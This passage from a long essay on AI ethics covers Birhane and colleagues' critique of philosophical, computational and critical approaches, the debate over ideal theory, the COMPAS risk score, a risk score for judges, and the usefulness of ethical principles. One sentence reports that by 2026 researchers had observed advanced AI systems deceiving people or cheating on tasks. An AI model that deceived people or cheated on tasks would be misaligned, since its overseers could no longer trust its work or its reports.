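Birhane and colleagues object to the theories as well as the lists. They write that canonical Western ethics, "from deontology to consequentialism", seeks principles that hold in every time, place and culture. In their view, the supposedly universal person behind these principles is a privileged, straight, white Western man. A philosopher could then believe he is reasoning for everyone while overlooking harms that people like him rarely suffer.

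There is some evidence that people are bad at this sort of imaginative exercise. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for a realistic answer. A hypothetical right of appeal, a safeguard a deontologist might recommend, increased trust only slightly. These results are awkward for Rawls's method, which asks people to choose rules as if they might turn out to be anyone. However, the study is about trust and the receipt of benefits, so it does not show that the theories have a specifically white or male bias.

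The guidelines come from a narrow part of the world. Jobin and colleagues traced 20 of the 84 to the United States and 14 to the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued one independently of an international body. The search method may explain part of this gap. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. That rule could easily have excluded South American guidelines in Spanish or Portuguese, but it is a weaker explanation for Africa, where many governments publish in English or French.

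The theories could still be right even if they came from a narrow group. Under the difference principle, which a white American professor developed, the algorithm that burdens single mothers is unjust. The claim that no group should suffer oppression is itself a universal moral principle, and critical scholars need it as much as anyone. Birhane and colleagues allow that searching for universal principles can be worthwhile, but doubt that it is useful for AI ethics. The charge seems to me stronger against philosophers' choice of examples and their guesses about other people's lives than against the principles themselves.

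Birhane and colleagues also complain that AI ethics neglects other traditions, including Black feminism, the ethics of care, and African and Asian ethics. They say these often start from practical problems and challenge oppressive social structures. Attempts to bring these traditions into AI ethics remain marginal, partly because few philosophy departments have anyone who can teach them.

These traditions would raise different questions about Amsterdam. Care ethicists start from the fact that people depend on one another, and might ask whether a caseworker with a list of flagged names still has time to find out what an applicant needs. In Ubuntu, a southern African tradition, a person becomes fully a person through relationships with others. An Ubuntu philosopher might ask what happens to a community that treats its poorest members with suspicion. Black feminists have long argued that racism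 and sexism combine, so they would check how the algorithm treats Black women, not only women and Black people separately.

But care ethics and Ubuntu are philosophy too, so their neglect is a good reason to change which philosophers AI ethicists read, but a poor reason to prefer critical work to philosophical work in general. Birhane and colleagues seem to recognise this when they refer to "marginalized philosophies". Their abstract restricts the category to the Western canon, although this isn't clear from the short label "philosophical".

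### Charles Mills and ideal theory

The political philosopher Charles Mills made a related attack on ideal theory in 2005. Ideal theorists work out what justice requires while setting aside actual injustice and its history. Many of them, including Rawls, assume "strict compliance", meaning that nearly everyone does what justice demands. Mills argued that this approach is itself an ideology. Every theorist has to simplify, but he objected to simplifications that hide domination and exploitation. He thought they served privileged people, who notice the gap between the ideal and reality least because their lives come closest to the ideal.

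In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) find the same habit in computational work. In their account, a fairness metric measures how far the actual world is from an imagined fair one, and correcting the algorithm is an attempt to close that gap. They argue that this method inherits three problems from ideal theory.

One criticism is that an incomplete ideal hides some injustices. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. The judge treats all groups equally, so a metric that compares groups shows nothing wrong, yet he violates each defendant's right to a proper hearing. Many metrics are also symmetric, meaning a gap of a given size counts the same whichever group it harms. A researcher who relies on such a metric ignores the history that may make one gap much worse than another.

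Another problem is that closing one gap between an actual society and a just one can make matters worse. Ending affirmative action now could remove a remedy for past discrimination while leaving its effects in place, yet some people argue for it because a just society would pay no attention to race. Fazelpour and Lipton's remaining objection is that a description of a world where everybody behaves well gives little help in assigning responsibility when people don't. If employers discriminate and schools fail poor children, for example, a welfare office still has to decide how much of the damage it should repair.

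Their alternative, non-ideal theory, starts from the complaints of the people affected. The researcher then looks for the causes and asks who can change them and who should. Ideals are still useful as hypotheses about what might help, but people should revise them if they fail in practice. In Amsterdam, this would mean asking why the pilot wrongly flagged women and whether the city should be using such a system, before choosing another metric.

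*Ideal theory in AI ethics* (Estrada, 2020) extends the criticism to the whole field and tries to explain why its researchers like ideals so much. AI ethicists come from many disciplines, and a lawyer and an engineer can more easily agree that fairness is good than on what it requires of a particular welfare office. Researchers in the field also depend on an industry that funds much of their work. Estrada thinks this dependence helps explain why they rarely argue for banning a technology and pay little attention to capitalism or to tech workers who organise against their employers. He offers his account as a charitable alternative to the view that AI ethics is just public relations.

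Estrada's account is plausible, but he supports it mostly with his own observations of the field. Researchers might also write about fairness metrics because they know how to, and he gives no way to tell the two explanations apart.

Philosophers also dispute Mills's argument. *What (if anything) is ideological about ideal theory?* argues that Mills did not show that the content of ideal theories necessarily distorts people's thinking, or explain how it sustains injustice. Brännmark (2025), in *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology*, treats ideal and non-ideal theory as ends of a continuum, which makes it harder to condemn a theory simply by classifying it as ideal. Ruíz and Berenstain, in *Critical Race Structuralism and Non-Ideal Theory*, warn that non-ideal theory can also conceal the violence of settler colonial societies, especially when theorists define it mainly as a response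 to ideal theory. Fazelpour and Lipton's examples, such as the judge who denies everyone parole, work even if Mills's broader claim about ideology is wrong.

### Philosophers on structural injustice

Gabriel's essay is a good test of the charge that philosophers ignore power, because it draws on Rawls, one of Mills's main targets. Gabriel concedes that Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, but argues that society's main institutions are now sociotechnical systems and that an algorithm's moral properties depend on the social system around it. He cites Virginia Eubanks's evidence that welfare offices collect more data about marginalised people and then use it to scrutinise them further. He also argues that fairness requires more than "de-biasing", and may require systems that actively counteract social inequality. Birhane, whom he thanks in the acknowledgements,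 would presumably agree with much of this.

The difference principle is also close to Birhane and colleagues' own standard, the benefit to people at the margins, although Rawls identified the worst-off mainly by goods such as income and wealth. A critic in Mills's tradition could object that Gabriel applies principles designed for a just society to an unjust one. Gabriel shows that a Rawlsian can recognise structural injustice, but he says less about how a city with a long history of discrimination should begin to repair that injustice.

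The journal issue that Zimmermann and colleagues introduced deals more directly with unjust conditions. In one paper, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that officials in a structurally unjust society act unjustly when they simply defer to an algorithm, because social conditions affect which cases are really alike. They argue that an official should sometimes suspend judgment and gather more information. In another, Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection, which need not be wrong in itself, becomes wrong when many employers or lenders use similar systems that shut the same person out everywhere. Benn and Lazar find that objections to online manipulation are fairly weak when they concern one user's rights but much stronger when they concern the collective power of those who hold the data. Lazar has since worked on when such power is justified.

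So the charge that philosophers neglect structural injustice is now too sweeping. It was fairer when Birhane and colleagues presented it in June 2022, before the journal issue's introduction appeared that August. Zimmermann and colleagues themselves wrote that political philosophers had so far done relatively little work on AI.

### Does talk of future AI distract from present harm?

Finally, Birhane and colleagues complain that philosophers drift towards hypothetical questions, such as "threats from super-intelligence", and neglect people whom AI already harms. Estrada, who shares many of their views, had written two years earlier that the field had "largely overcome" its early obsession with superintelligence. The distinction between hypothetical and present dangers has also become less clear. By 2026, researchers were observing advanced AI systems that deceived people or cheated on tasks,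 so work on misbehaving AI no longer relied only on thought experiments.

The worry about distraction is common. Participants in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing issues. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

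Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then judged what AI could cause, how likely it was and how large the impact would be.

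The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The increase in the third was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen.

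One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the same headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment instead found an increase of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Participants in every group of that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

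This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care less about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about Birhane and colleagues' complaint, which concerns what researchers choose to study. Survey participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a researcher who spends three years on superintelligence cannot spend them on welfare algorithms, and a funder has to divide a limited budget between the two. Testing this complaint would require tracing grants, jobs and publications over time and estimating where the money and people would otherwise have gone.

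## How does a critical approach study an AI system?

The division of research money between distant and present dangers is partly a question of power, and critical researchers start with power whatever system they study. They use the word to include more than one person giving orders to another. Philosophers and political scientists hold four main views of power, and the evidence a researcher looks for depends on which view they take.

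### Four views of power

On the dispositional view, power is the ability to bring something about. A police force that can identify every face at a demonstration has this power even if it never does so. The philosopher Peter Morriss, who defended the view, warned against confusing power with the instrument that provides it. Face recognition software gives the police little power unless they also have photographs to search and officers to act on a match. Weaker parties can also gain abilities, as when a tenant uses a translation program to read her lease.

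The episodic view treats power as something one party exercises over another. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined it, roughly, as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. A delivery company exercises power in this sense when it programs its app to suspend couriers who turn down too many orders, because the couriers then accept trips they would have refused.

Systemic power lies in the laws, customs and institutions that let some people control others. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, give the example of an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Because the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help, even if nobody intended it to.

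The constitutive view, which owes most to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, is that power also forms the people who live under it. For example, job applicants who expect software to grade their video interviews may practise a certain smile and accent until they become habits.

The four views are compatible, and Brisha Borden's case could involve all of them. The judge exercised episodic power when he raised her bond. The law of money bail gave him the power to do so, and Northpointe's secrecy kept her from checking her score. If she came to see herself as a likely criminal because of that score, power would also have been constitutive. Systemic and constitutive power are harder to show. Court records are enough to document the bond, but a claim about systemic power requires comparing her treatment with how the institution treats other people, and a claim about constitutive power requires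 evidence of how Borden saw herself before and after the score.

### The traditions behind the approach

The word "critical" comes from the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno in the early 1930s. Like Karl Marx, they wanted to change society as well as understand it, and their goal was emancipation, or freeing people from domination. They criticised the existing society by its own standards rather than designing an ideal one. Such a critic might judge a court by its own promise of equal treatment. The founders wrote about technology mostly as part of capitalism, so writers on AI have borrowed their goal more than their conclusions.

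Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, draws on this tradition, and on feminism and postcolonial studies, for what he calls a power-aware ethics. He first asks how an arrangement came to seem natural and who profits from it, and only then turns to moral judgments and proposals for regulation. His critique starts with the term "AI". He argues that today's systems mostly capture human intelligence, although companies present AI as machine intelligence. For example, when people tag their friends in photographs, they supply labels for face recognition.

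Mühlhoff closes the book with a *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, which lists questions to ask about any system, such as who gains power, who goes unheard and what business model drives it. He also thinks the "value alignment problem", usually understood as getting AI systems to act on human values, is really a problem about the companies that build them and should be solved by regulating the industry. He is scathing about researchers who look for bias or measure fairness, and says they provide the industry with a free service. That can't be true of all of them, since ProPublica's journalists measured the error rates of COMPAS and its maker spent considerable effort trying to refute their findings. Mühlhoff's own chapter on bias includes a table of how COMPAS performed on 7,214 defendants.

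A more basic difficulty is that he recommends seeing AI as a network of people, machines and business interests because this makes criticism possible, not "because it is truer". He says he is writing for sympathetic readers, not to win over sceptics. But a county official deciding whether to renew a contract may well be a sceptic, and will want to know whether the description is accurate.

The argument that tools are not neutral comes from science and technology studies, the field that examines how society and technology shape each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the philosopher Langdon Winner, who argued in the 1970s and 1980s that those who develop a technology benefit most, while disadvantaged people are harmed most. His best-known example was a set of bridges on Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built low to keep out buses and the poor and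 Black New Yorkers who depended on them. Later scholars disputed this story, and their doubts are a reminder that a harmful effect does not prove that anyone intended it.

Critical race theory, which grew out of US legal scholarship in the 1970s and 1980s, treats racism as part of how institutions ordinarily work. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin applied this idea to software in her 2019 book *Race After Technology*. She uses the phrase "the New Jim Code", an allusion to the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, for technologies that reproduce old inequalities while appearing more objective than the openly racist practices before them. According to a passage that Mohamed and colleagues quote, this happens because designers "are not thinking carefully about systemic racism". Benjamin also describes race itself as a technology, because people invented it and use it to sort other people.

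COMPAS fits her description well because it is presented as a neutral score and contains no question about race. But a formula can also make discrimination easier to detect. ProPublica could compare thousands of scores, whereas the judge who heard Borden's case could not remember the case.

Black feminists contributed two ideas that critical researchers often use. One is intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 term for the way racism and sexism combine. She discussed a case in which Black women sued General Motors over layoffs. The court noted that the company had employed women for years, but those women were white. It refused to let the plaintiffs bring a combined claim of race and sex discrimination.

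The other idea is the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's distinction between knowledge, which people can get from books, and wisdom, which they get from experience and need to survive oppression. Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, makes this distinction part of a "relational ethics". She contrasts it with a "rational" worldview, running from Plato through Descartes and Newton to data science, in which a detached observer looks for certain and timeless facts. Relational ethics starts instead from people's ties to one another, as ubuntu does, and from the experience of the people a system harms most.

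The version in Birhane's thesis has four tenets. Researchers should put human relations at the centre of knowledge, value understanding above prediction, recognise that machine learning changes the society it describes, and stop thinking of bias as a departure from the correct description. Suppose a company has always rejected women, and a hiring program trained on its records does the same. On Birhane's view, the data may describe the company quite accurately, and the company has to change. An engineer might instead say that the data are wrong. *Five views on the foundations of data science* makes a related point in discussing her work: people who set out to "fix" bias assume there is a single correct answer to find.

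Birhane says she mainly offers criticism and not solutions, though she allows that technical work can be part of the remedy. Her contrast between the two worldviews is too neat. Borden knew better than any statistician what two nights in jail were like, but people had to count errors across many cases, not just hers, to learn that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones.

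Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein are more comfortable with quantitative methods. Their 2020 book *Data Feminism* sets out seven principles for working with data. The first two are to examine power and to challenge it, and others include considering context and recognising the hidden labour behind datasets. They admire people who collect data that institutions neglect, such as María Salguero, who has used press reports to map killings of women in Mexico because the official records were so poor.

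Disability studies also questions what counts as "normal". Many of its scholars argue that people are disabled largely by their surroundings, such as a building with stairs and no ramp. Exam software that treats looking away from the screen as a sign of cheating can create a similar barrier for a student with a tic. A computational researcher might collect more examples of such students, while a disability scholar would first ask why the college assumes that honest students keep their eyes on the screen.

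### Colonial history

Decolonial scholars study coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Mohamed and colleagues find it in three aspects of AI. Algorithmic oppression is the unjust treatment of a group through automated systems, as in biased policing software. Algorithmic exploitation includes the low-paid labelling of training data, much of it in former colonies. Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules and standards concentrate power in a few hands. In 2019, for example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows because they felt it did not represent their interests.

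One form of exploitation is testing a product on people with little legal protection. Mohamed and colleagues say that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election before using them in Britain and the United States, partly because Nigeria and Kenya had weaker data protection. The dates only partly support this, since Kenya voted in August 2017, nine months after the US presidential election that made the company notorious.

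History can explain what a comparison of wages leaves out, such as why a particular country has weak labour laws. But it can also be given too much weight. A company looking for cheap English-speaking workers would end up in many former British colonies whatever its managers thought of empire. Mohamed and colleagues recognise some of the risks of this approach. They say that labelling work also brings income and flexibility, and warn against reducing the world to "West and the rest".

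### Reform or refusal?

Critical scholars disagree most sharply about whether to reform AI systems or refuse them. Mohamed and colleagues support reform. They recommend "critical technical practice", an idea from the AI researcher Philip Agre, in which engineers continue to build systems while questioning the assumptions in their own work. They also want powerful institutions to learn from the people they usually instruct, and think AI might help to undo colonial patterns. In one of their examples, researchers used machine learning to look for disparities in medical care by race, gender and type of insurance.

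Abolitionists are more doubtful. Their name refers to the movements to abolish slavery and, later, prisons, and Benjamin's subtitle includes the phrase "abolitionist tools". They generally judge a reform by whether it shrinks a harmful institution or helps it survive. Text messages that remind defendants of their court dates would pass this test if they kept people out of jail. A fairer risk score might fail, because it gives the court a better excuse for detaining people based on predictions.

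Refusal can extend well beyond the courts. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal issue that Ben Green edited, Jonnie Penn calls on societies to "decomputerize" and Jenny Ungbha Korn asks for an ethics of technology based on critical race theory. Elettra Bietti looks for a position between companies that use ethics as a cover and critics who dismiss ethics altogether. In their editorial, Green and Kathy Pham, who co-founded the Harvard working group behind the issue, acknowledge that the contributors disagree about how to deal with the technology industry.

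Mühlhoff doesn't fit neatly on either side. He wants citizens to ask whether a company should be allowed to use a technology at all, but he relies on the democratic state to enforce the answer. This is awkward for anyone who sees the state as the problem, as prison abolitionists often do. Birhane et al. (2022) leave both options open. They say that some systems may be oppressive simply because of where people apply them, which implies that others may not be.

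Whether refusing a system helps anyone depends on what the institution would do without it, which differs between a courtroom, a hospital and a border, so neither side can win this argument in general.

### A critical study of COMPAS

Critical researchers have no standard procedure to compare with choosing a metric and calculating it. But the questions these writers raise can be put in a workable order:

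1. Find out who commissioned the system, who uses it and who is subject to it.
2. Trace the history of the institution and its data.
3. Name the groups that the system harms.
4. Involve those groups in the work.
5. Consider not building the system.

Broward County chose COMPAS in response to crowded jails. The county was the customer, judges were the users, and the people subject to the system were under arrest and could not choose a different one. Other places adopted risk scores as a reform. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, many cities, counties and states turned to them after recognising the injustice of cash bail.

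Judges also have their own interests. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to cope with competing pressures. For example, a judge who expects criticism for releasing someone could point to a low score. Interviews can show that judges use the scores for purposes unrelated to their accuracy, though not how often this happens.

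*Reprogramming Fairness* notes that US criminal justice has used actuarial tools, which estimate risk from group statistics, for nearly a century. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners for parole on factors that included nationality and social types such as "hobo". The questions in COMPAS are more acceptable, but it also sorts people by their background and associates.

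### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

The history of the data matters even more, because nobody observes reoffending directly, so courts and researchers usually count new arrests instead. Suppose two men each have a 40 per cent chance of committing an assault after release. If police make an arrest for 50 per cent of assaults in the first man's town and 30 per cent in the second's, the men's chances of rearrest are 20 and 12 per cent. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first man as much riskier, although both are equally likely to commit an assault.

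Ample evidence shows that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop. Some researchers therefore test risk scores on arrests for violent crime, which they consider less biased. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Every incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white.

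Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, mainly because police forces dealing with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases overall. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence when the victims are Black, or that Black residents may be less willing to cooperate with the police after a history of discrimination.

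A simple account of over-policing would not predict this. If arrests for assault understate offending more in Black areas than in white ones, a score trained on those arrests might underestimate some Black defendants' risk. The same pattern would also mean that the police fail Black victims. A study of who gets wrongly flagged would miss these victims, because they are not defendants and so do not appear in the COMPAS data.

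The study does not measure the error in Broward County's data, because Florida is not among the 16 states. It also covers only crimes that police knew about. When Fogliato and colleagues used a statistical model to try to isolate the effect of an offender's race, the strength and even the direction of the effect changed with the sample of crimes. They conclude that these records alone are not enough to correct the bias.

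Computer scientists have nevertheless used the COMPAS dataset repeatedly to test fairness methods. Birhane and colleagues examined how papers at the two main AI ethics conferences treat it, and found that many mention ProPublica's study only briefly before proposing a fairer way to predict reoffending. Most do not discuss what it means to "reoffend" in a society that expects crime from some people more than others. Many also do not address how the dataset came about, what information went into the score, or whether a better score would leave marginalised groups worse off overall.

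Birhane and colleagues' main example is a paper by Taskesen and co-authors, which uses COMPAS to demonstrate a statistical test of fairness and warns that a "vicious" inspector might misuse such a test. Birhane and colleagues reply that an ordinary inspector doing the job as intended can also contribute to racial violence, because the harm comes from the normal working of the courts. They add that the effort to perfect risk scores keeps other questions out of AI ethics, such as how to help people return to society after prison.

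A statistician could fairly defend some of the omissions by saying that a paper about a new test has no room for the history of American prisons. But a paper that doesn't discuss its use of arrests to measure reoffending weakens its own technical result. As Fogliato and colleagues point out, a score can pass a fairness metric for rearrest and fail the same metric for actual reoffending. Birhane and colleagues' evidence would be stronger if they had counted how many papers made each omission instead of writing "many" and "most".

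### Who should decide, and whether to build

A list of the groups harmed in Broward County should start with Black defendants but include others. ProPublica also found that women were about 19 per cent more likely than comparable men to get a higher score. Its headline results and most of the debate that followed compared Black with white defendants. Someone who had read Crenshaw would want separate figures for Black women such as Borden, and would also want to know about people too poor to pay a bond, whatever their race.

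Involving these groups means giving them a part in the work, not just asking for comments on a finished product. Birhane and colleagues praise Krafft and co-authors, who worked with community organisers and people who had experienced marginalisation to develop a toolkit for auditing AI systems. Mohamed and colleagues mention citizens' juries and research that communities help to direct. In Broward County, such a group might have objected to the question of whether a defendant's parent had ever gone to jail. It might also have asked why the county was buying a risk score instead of paying for transport to court. If consultation starts after the county has signed the contract, it can still deal with the complaint about the question, but probably not the one about buying the score.

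One option is therefore not to build the system. Pilar Weiss of the Community Justice Exchange, a US reform group, told The Intercept (2020) that risk assessments are "flawed, racist, classist tools". However, refusing the tool would not by itself have released anyone in Broward County, because judges there could have gone on setting bail by instinct.

Kentucky shows how hard this choice can be. In the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study described in The Intercept. The effect was larger for people with low or moderate scores, but it soon faded as judges returned to their old habits. An abolitionist can argue that the tool failed to deliver the promised reform, while a reformer can argue that it worked when judges followed it, so the state should have limited their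 discretion.

The critical case against COMPAS is therefore stronger than the case for simply removing it. Removing COMPAS while also ending money bail, or limiting the grounds for detention, would change much more than just returning the decision to the same judge with the same powers.

### A risk score for judges

Another way to shift attention from defendants to the court is to predict the court's behavior instead of theirs. In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to study the powerful as well as the poor. *Studying up*, which Chelsea Barabas and colleagues published in 2020, applies this advice to research on algorithmic fairness. In their case study, on pretrial risk assessment, they ask about the people who run the courts instead of asking the usual questions about defendants.

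In *Judicial Risk Assessment*, Agwunobi, Barabas and colleagues built an algorithm that scores judges on the risk of unlawfully jailing someone before trial. They describe it as a "speculative project". It predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, whereas pretrial tools usually predict a defendant's "failure to appear" in court.

*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* explains how the team did it. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review the decision if the defendant was still in jail 24 hours later. The team therefore counted a failure whenever someone remained in jail on an unaffordable bond for more than 48 hours. They combined court records with facts about the judges that courts do not collect, such as age, marital status and education, which they looked up on the web. Then they tried several types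 of model and chose one that police software had also used to predict crime.

They report a score of 79 per cent on AUC, a standard measure of the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the predicted outcome above one without it. Guessing would score 50 per cent. They give 66.4 per cent for the Public Safety Assessment and an accuracy of 65 per cent for COMPAS, and conclude that their model is a substantial improvement. The comparison is weak because accuracy and AUC are different measures, and because a judge's bail decisions may be easier to predict than whether someone will commit a crime.

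The label, a stay of more than 48 hours, does not prove that a judge violated the Constitution in a particular case, just as an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime. A judge could reasonably object to being graded on such evidence and on his marital status. Defendants can object to COMPAS on the same grounds, but courts are much less likely to listen to them.

The team also ran into an obstacle that researchers who study defendants rarely face. They had obtained the court records to study trends in bail decisions, but the state paused that study because it considered questions about judges' behaviour too politically risky. The team later reused the data for the risk score. Court records are formally public, but courts often make them so hard to get that volunteers in New York and Massachusetts sit in courtrooms and write down what the judges decide.

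## Are these really three separate approaches?

The algorithm that scores judges is a machine learning model, and its makers built it to challenge the power of the courts. It is therefore computational, like COMPAS, but also strongly critical. If AI ethics really has three separate approaches, we should be able to say which one this project belongs to.

A good division of a field should lead two people who read the same paper to put it in the same category. It should also rest on one kind of difference, or at least have a rule for cases where several differences conflict. A restaurant guide with chapters called Italian, Vegetarian and Cheap would help people find dinner, but a cheap Italian restaurant that serves no meat would belong in all three, and it would make little sense to ask whether Italian restaurants are better than cheap ones.

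Birhane and colleagues' categories have a similar problem. "Computational" describes a method, "philosophical" a discipline and "critical" an aim, so one researcher can have all three. They say that the categories overlap but give no rule for sorting papers, and they didn't use the categories in their own survey. Instead, they recorded whether each paper was concrete or abstract, how seriously it dealt with unequal harm, and whether it named the groups affected. Pairs of annotators agreed on nearly all of these labels, so it would have been feasible to test whether they also agreed on which of the three approaches a paper took. The survey data can't easily replace that test, because the "abstract" label covers both philosophers' thought experiments and purely mathematical treatments of fairness.

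Overlap between the categories does little harm when they are used to introduce newcomers to the field. It matters more when someone ranks them. For example, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis programs used error rates to expose a harm to darker-skinned women, so it could be credited to both the computational and the critical approach.

### Is all AI ethics about power?

The philosopher Rosalie Waelen argued in 2022 that AI ethics as a whole resembles a critical theory. She uses the term broadly, for any study of power that aims to free people from domination, so it includes feminism and postcolonial thought as well as the Frankfurt School. Her main evidence is the principles that Jobin and colleagues found in 84 sets of guidelines. She asks what each of the most common principles protects.

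For Waelen, transparency is about empowerment because it gives people an ability, which is power in the dispositional sense. A woman who learns why a welfare office flagged her application, for example, can check the reasons and may be able to correct a mistake. Fairness concerns the power that others have over people. Sometimes one official uses an algorithm against one applicant, but more often institutions limit what a whole group can do, and fairness then aims at emancipation from those limits. Waelen treats privacy as control over who knows what about you, and trust as a relationship in which someone has power over you and you don't need to worry that they will abuse it.

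Santa Clara University's ethics centre similarly argues that people who ask engineers to consider who receives the benefits and burdens of a technology are already talking about justice and power, because they are talking about ethics.

This redescription works, but maybe too easily, since nearly any moral concern involves what someone can do or what others can do to them. Waelen herself finds the link to power weaker for the principles of avoiding harm and doing good. If a medical program misses a tumour, the patient may lose years of life, and calling this a loss of power adds little. Transparency can also increase without a change in power. Northpointe became slightly more transparent when it told ProPublica the basics of its formula, but the county had the same power over Brisha Borden as before.

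Waelen's thesis would also make it meaningless to claim that critical work serves marginalised groups better than other AI ethics, because if all AI ethics is critical, there is no other work to compare it with. She isn't defending that claim, however. She accepts that work based on principles has paid too little attention to its social and political setting, and she recommends analysing power as a remedy. I find her recommendation persuasive, but her thesis is too generous as a description of the field, because people can hope to prevent domination without studying how it works, and Birhane and colleagues complain that too few researchers study it.

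### Ethics *and* AI, *in* AI and *of* AI

Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, sorts the field by what researchers are trying to do. His *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* gives these definitions, in simplified form:

- Ethics *and* AI compares a system's tasks and goals with moral commitments that people already have, such as human rights. It requires little knowledge of how the system works inside.
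- Ethics *in* AI tries to build such commitments into the system, through the training data, the training process or the finished model.
- Ethics *of* AI studies how a system and the shared activities around it, such as medicine or education, affect each other.

One moral theory can serve all of these purposes. Ratti's example is the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a policy by what people are actually able to do and be as a result. The United Nations took this approach in a 2019 roadmap that assessed AI against the UN's development goals and human rights, an example of ethics *and* AI. Alex London and Hoda Heidari turned the theory into a formal model for designing systems that assist people, which is ethics *in* AI.

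Ratti illustrates ethics *of* AI with a bicycle. The same bicycle extends what a person can do much further in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in the Amazon rainforest. The US health-risk algorithm described earlier was flawed for a similar reason, since a patient's spending indicated need only if the patient could get care.

This division is more informative than Birhane and colleagues' about the skills a researcher needs. Someone who does ethics *in* AI at a company has to understand how the system works and how to persuade managers to accept a constraint that may reduce profits. A philosopher who assesses the system against human rights needs neither skill.

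But the division is not much use for finding work on power. Ratti puts Waelen's paper under ethics *and* AI because it compares the goals of AI systems with an existing commitment to emancipation. This places it in the same category as the lists of principles whose weaknesses it was meant to remedy. Ratti also did not choose his papers systematically, and he gives no definite answer on whether his three kinds compete with or complement each other.

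### Are ethical principles useless?

Ratti's division is most interesting when applied to a dispute about principles. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls them meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because people can interpret the words to suit themselves; even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because technology companies, and the degree courses that supply their engineers, mostly neglect ethics, and toothless because a company that ignores them faces no penalty. Munn adds that they are dangerous, since they use up money and expertise that could go to something better.

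Ratti thinks some of this criticism rests on a misunderstanding. People can follow a rule, but they have to weigh principles against each other. He compares principles to a constitution, which gives a general direction and leaves communities to work out specific standards. One precedent is the Belmont Report of the 1970s, which set out three broad principles for research on human subjects in the United States. On this view, a critic who complains that a programmer can't tell from "fairness" what to build is judging ethics *and* AI by the goals of ethics *in* AI.

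That is a good answer to the claim that principles are meaningless. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what it meant for COMPAS to be fair, but a county could still have used the principle of fairness to demand that Northpointe choose a definition, defend it and publish the results.

It is a weaker answer to the other charges. Courts usually enforce a constitution, whereas Ratti relies on communities to turn principles into standards, and Munn cites evidence that software developers often don't. In one experiment, telling developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions compared with a control group. In another study, all the people interviewed at five companies developing AI said that ethics was important but that their development work did not take it into account.

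Munn also fits Ratti's diagnosis only in part. He recommends narrower work, such as accuracy tests, audits and records of where a dataset came from, which is close to ethics *in* AI. But he also wants broader work on what he calls AI justice, which would examine systems of oppression and involve people who rarely have a say, such as children and migrants. Birhane and colleagues' categories describe his position better, because he criticises one sort of philosophical work on both computational and critical grounds.

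In an interview that Hendrix (2022) introduces in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, Munn was milder than his title suggests. Asked whether it was fruitless for a professional body to have a code of ethics, he called it "good as a starting point", provided that members agree on what its terms mean in their own work. For a group of engineers, transparency might mean showing users how a system reaches its decisions. This is close to Ratti's picture of a community filling in the details of a constitution, so the two seem to disagree mainly about how often communities do this.

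### Liberal and critical search engines

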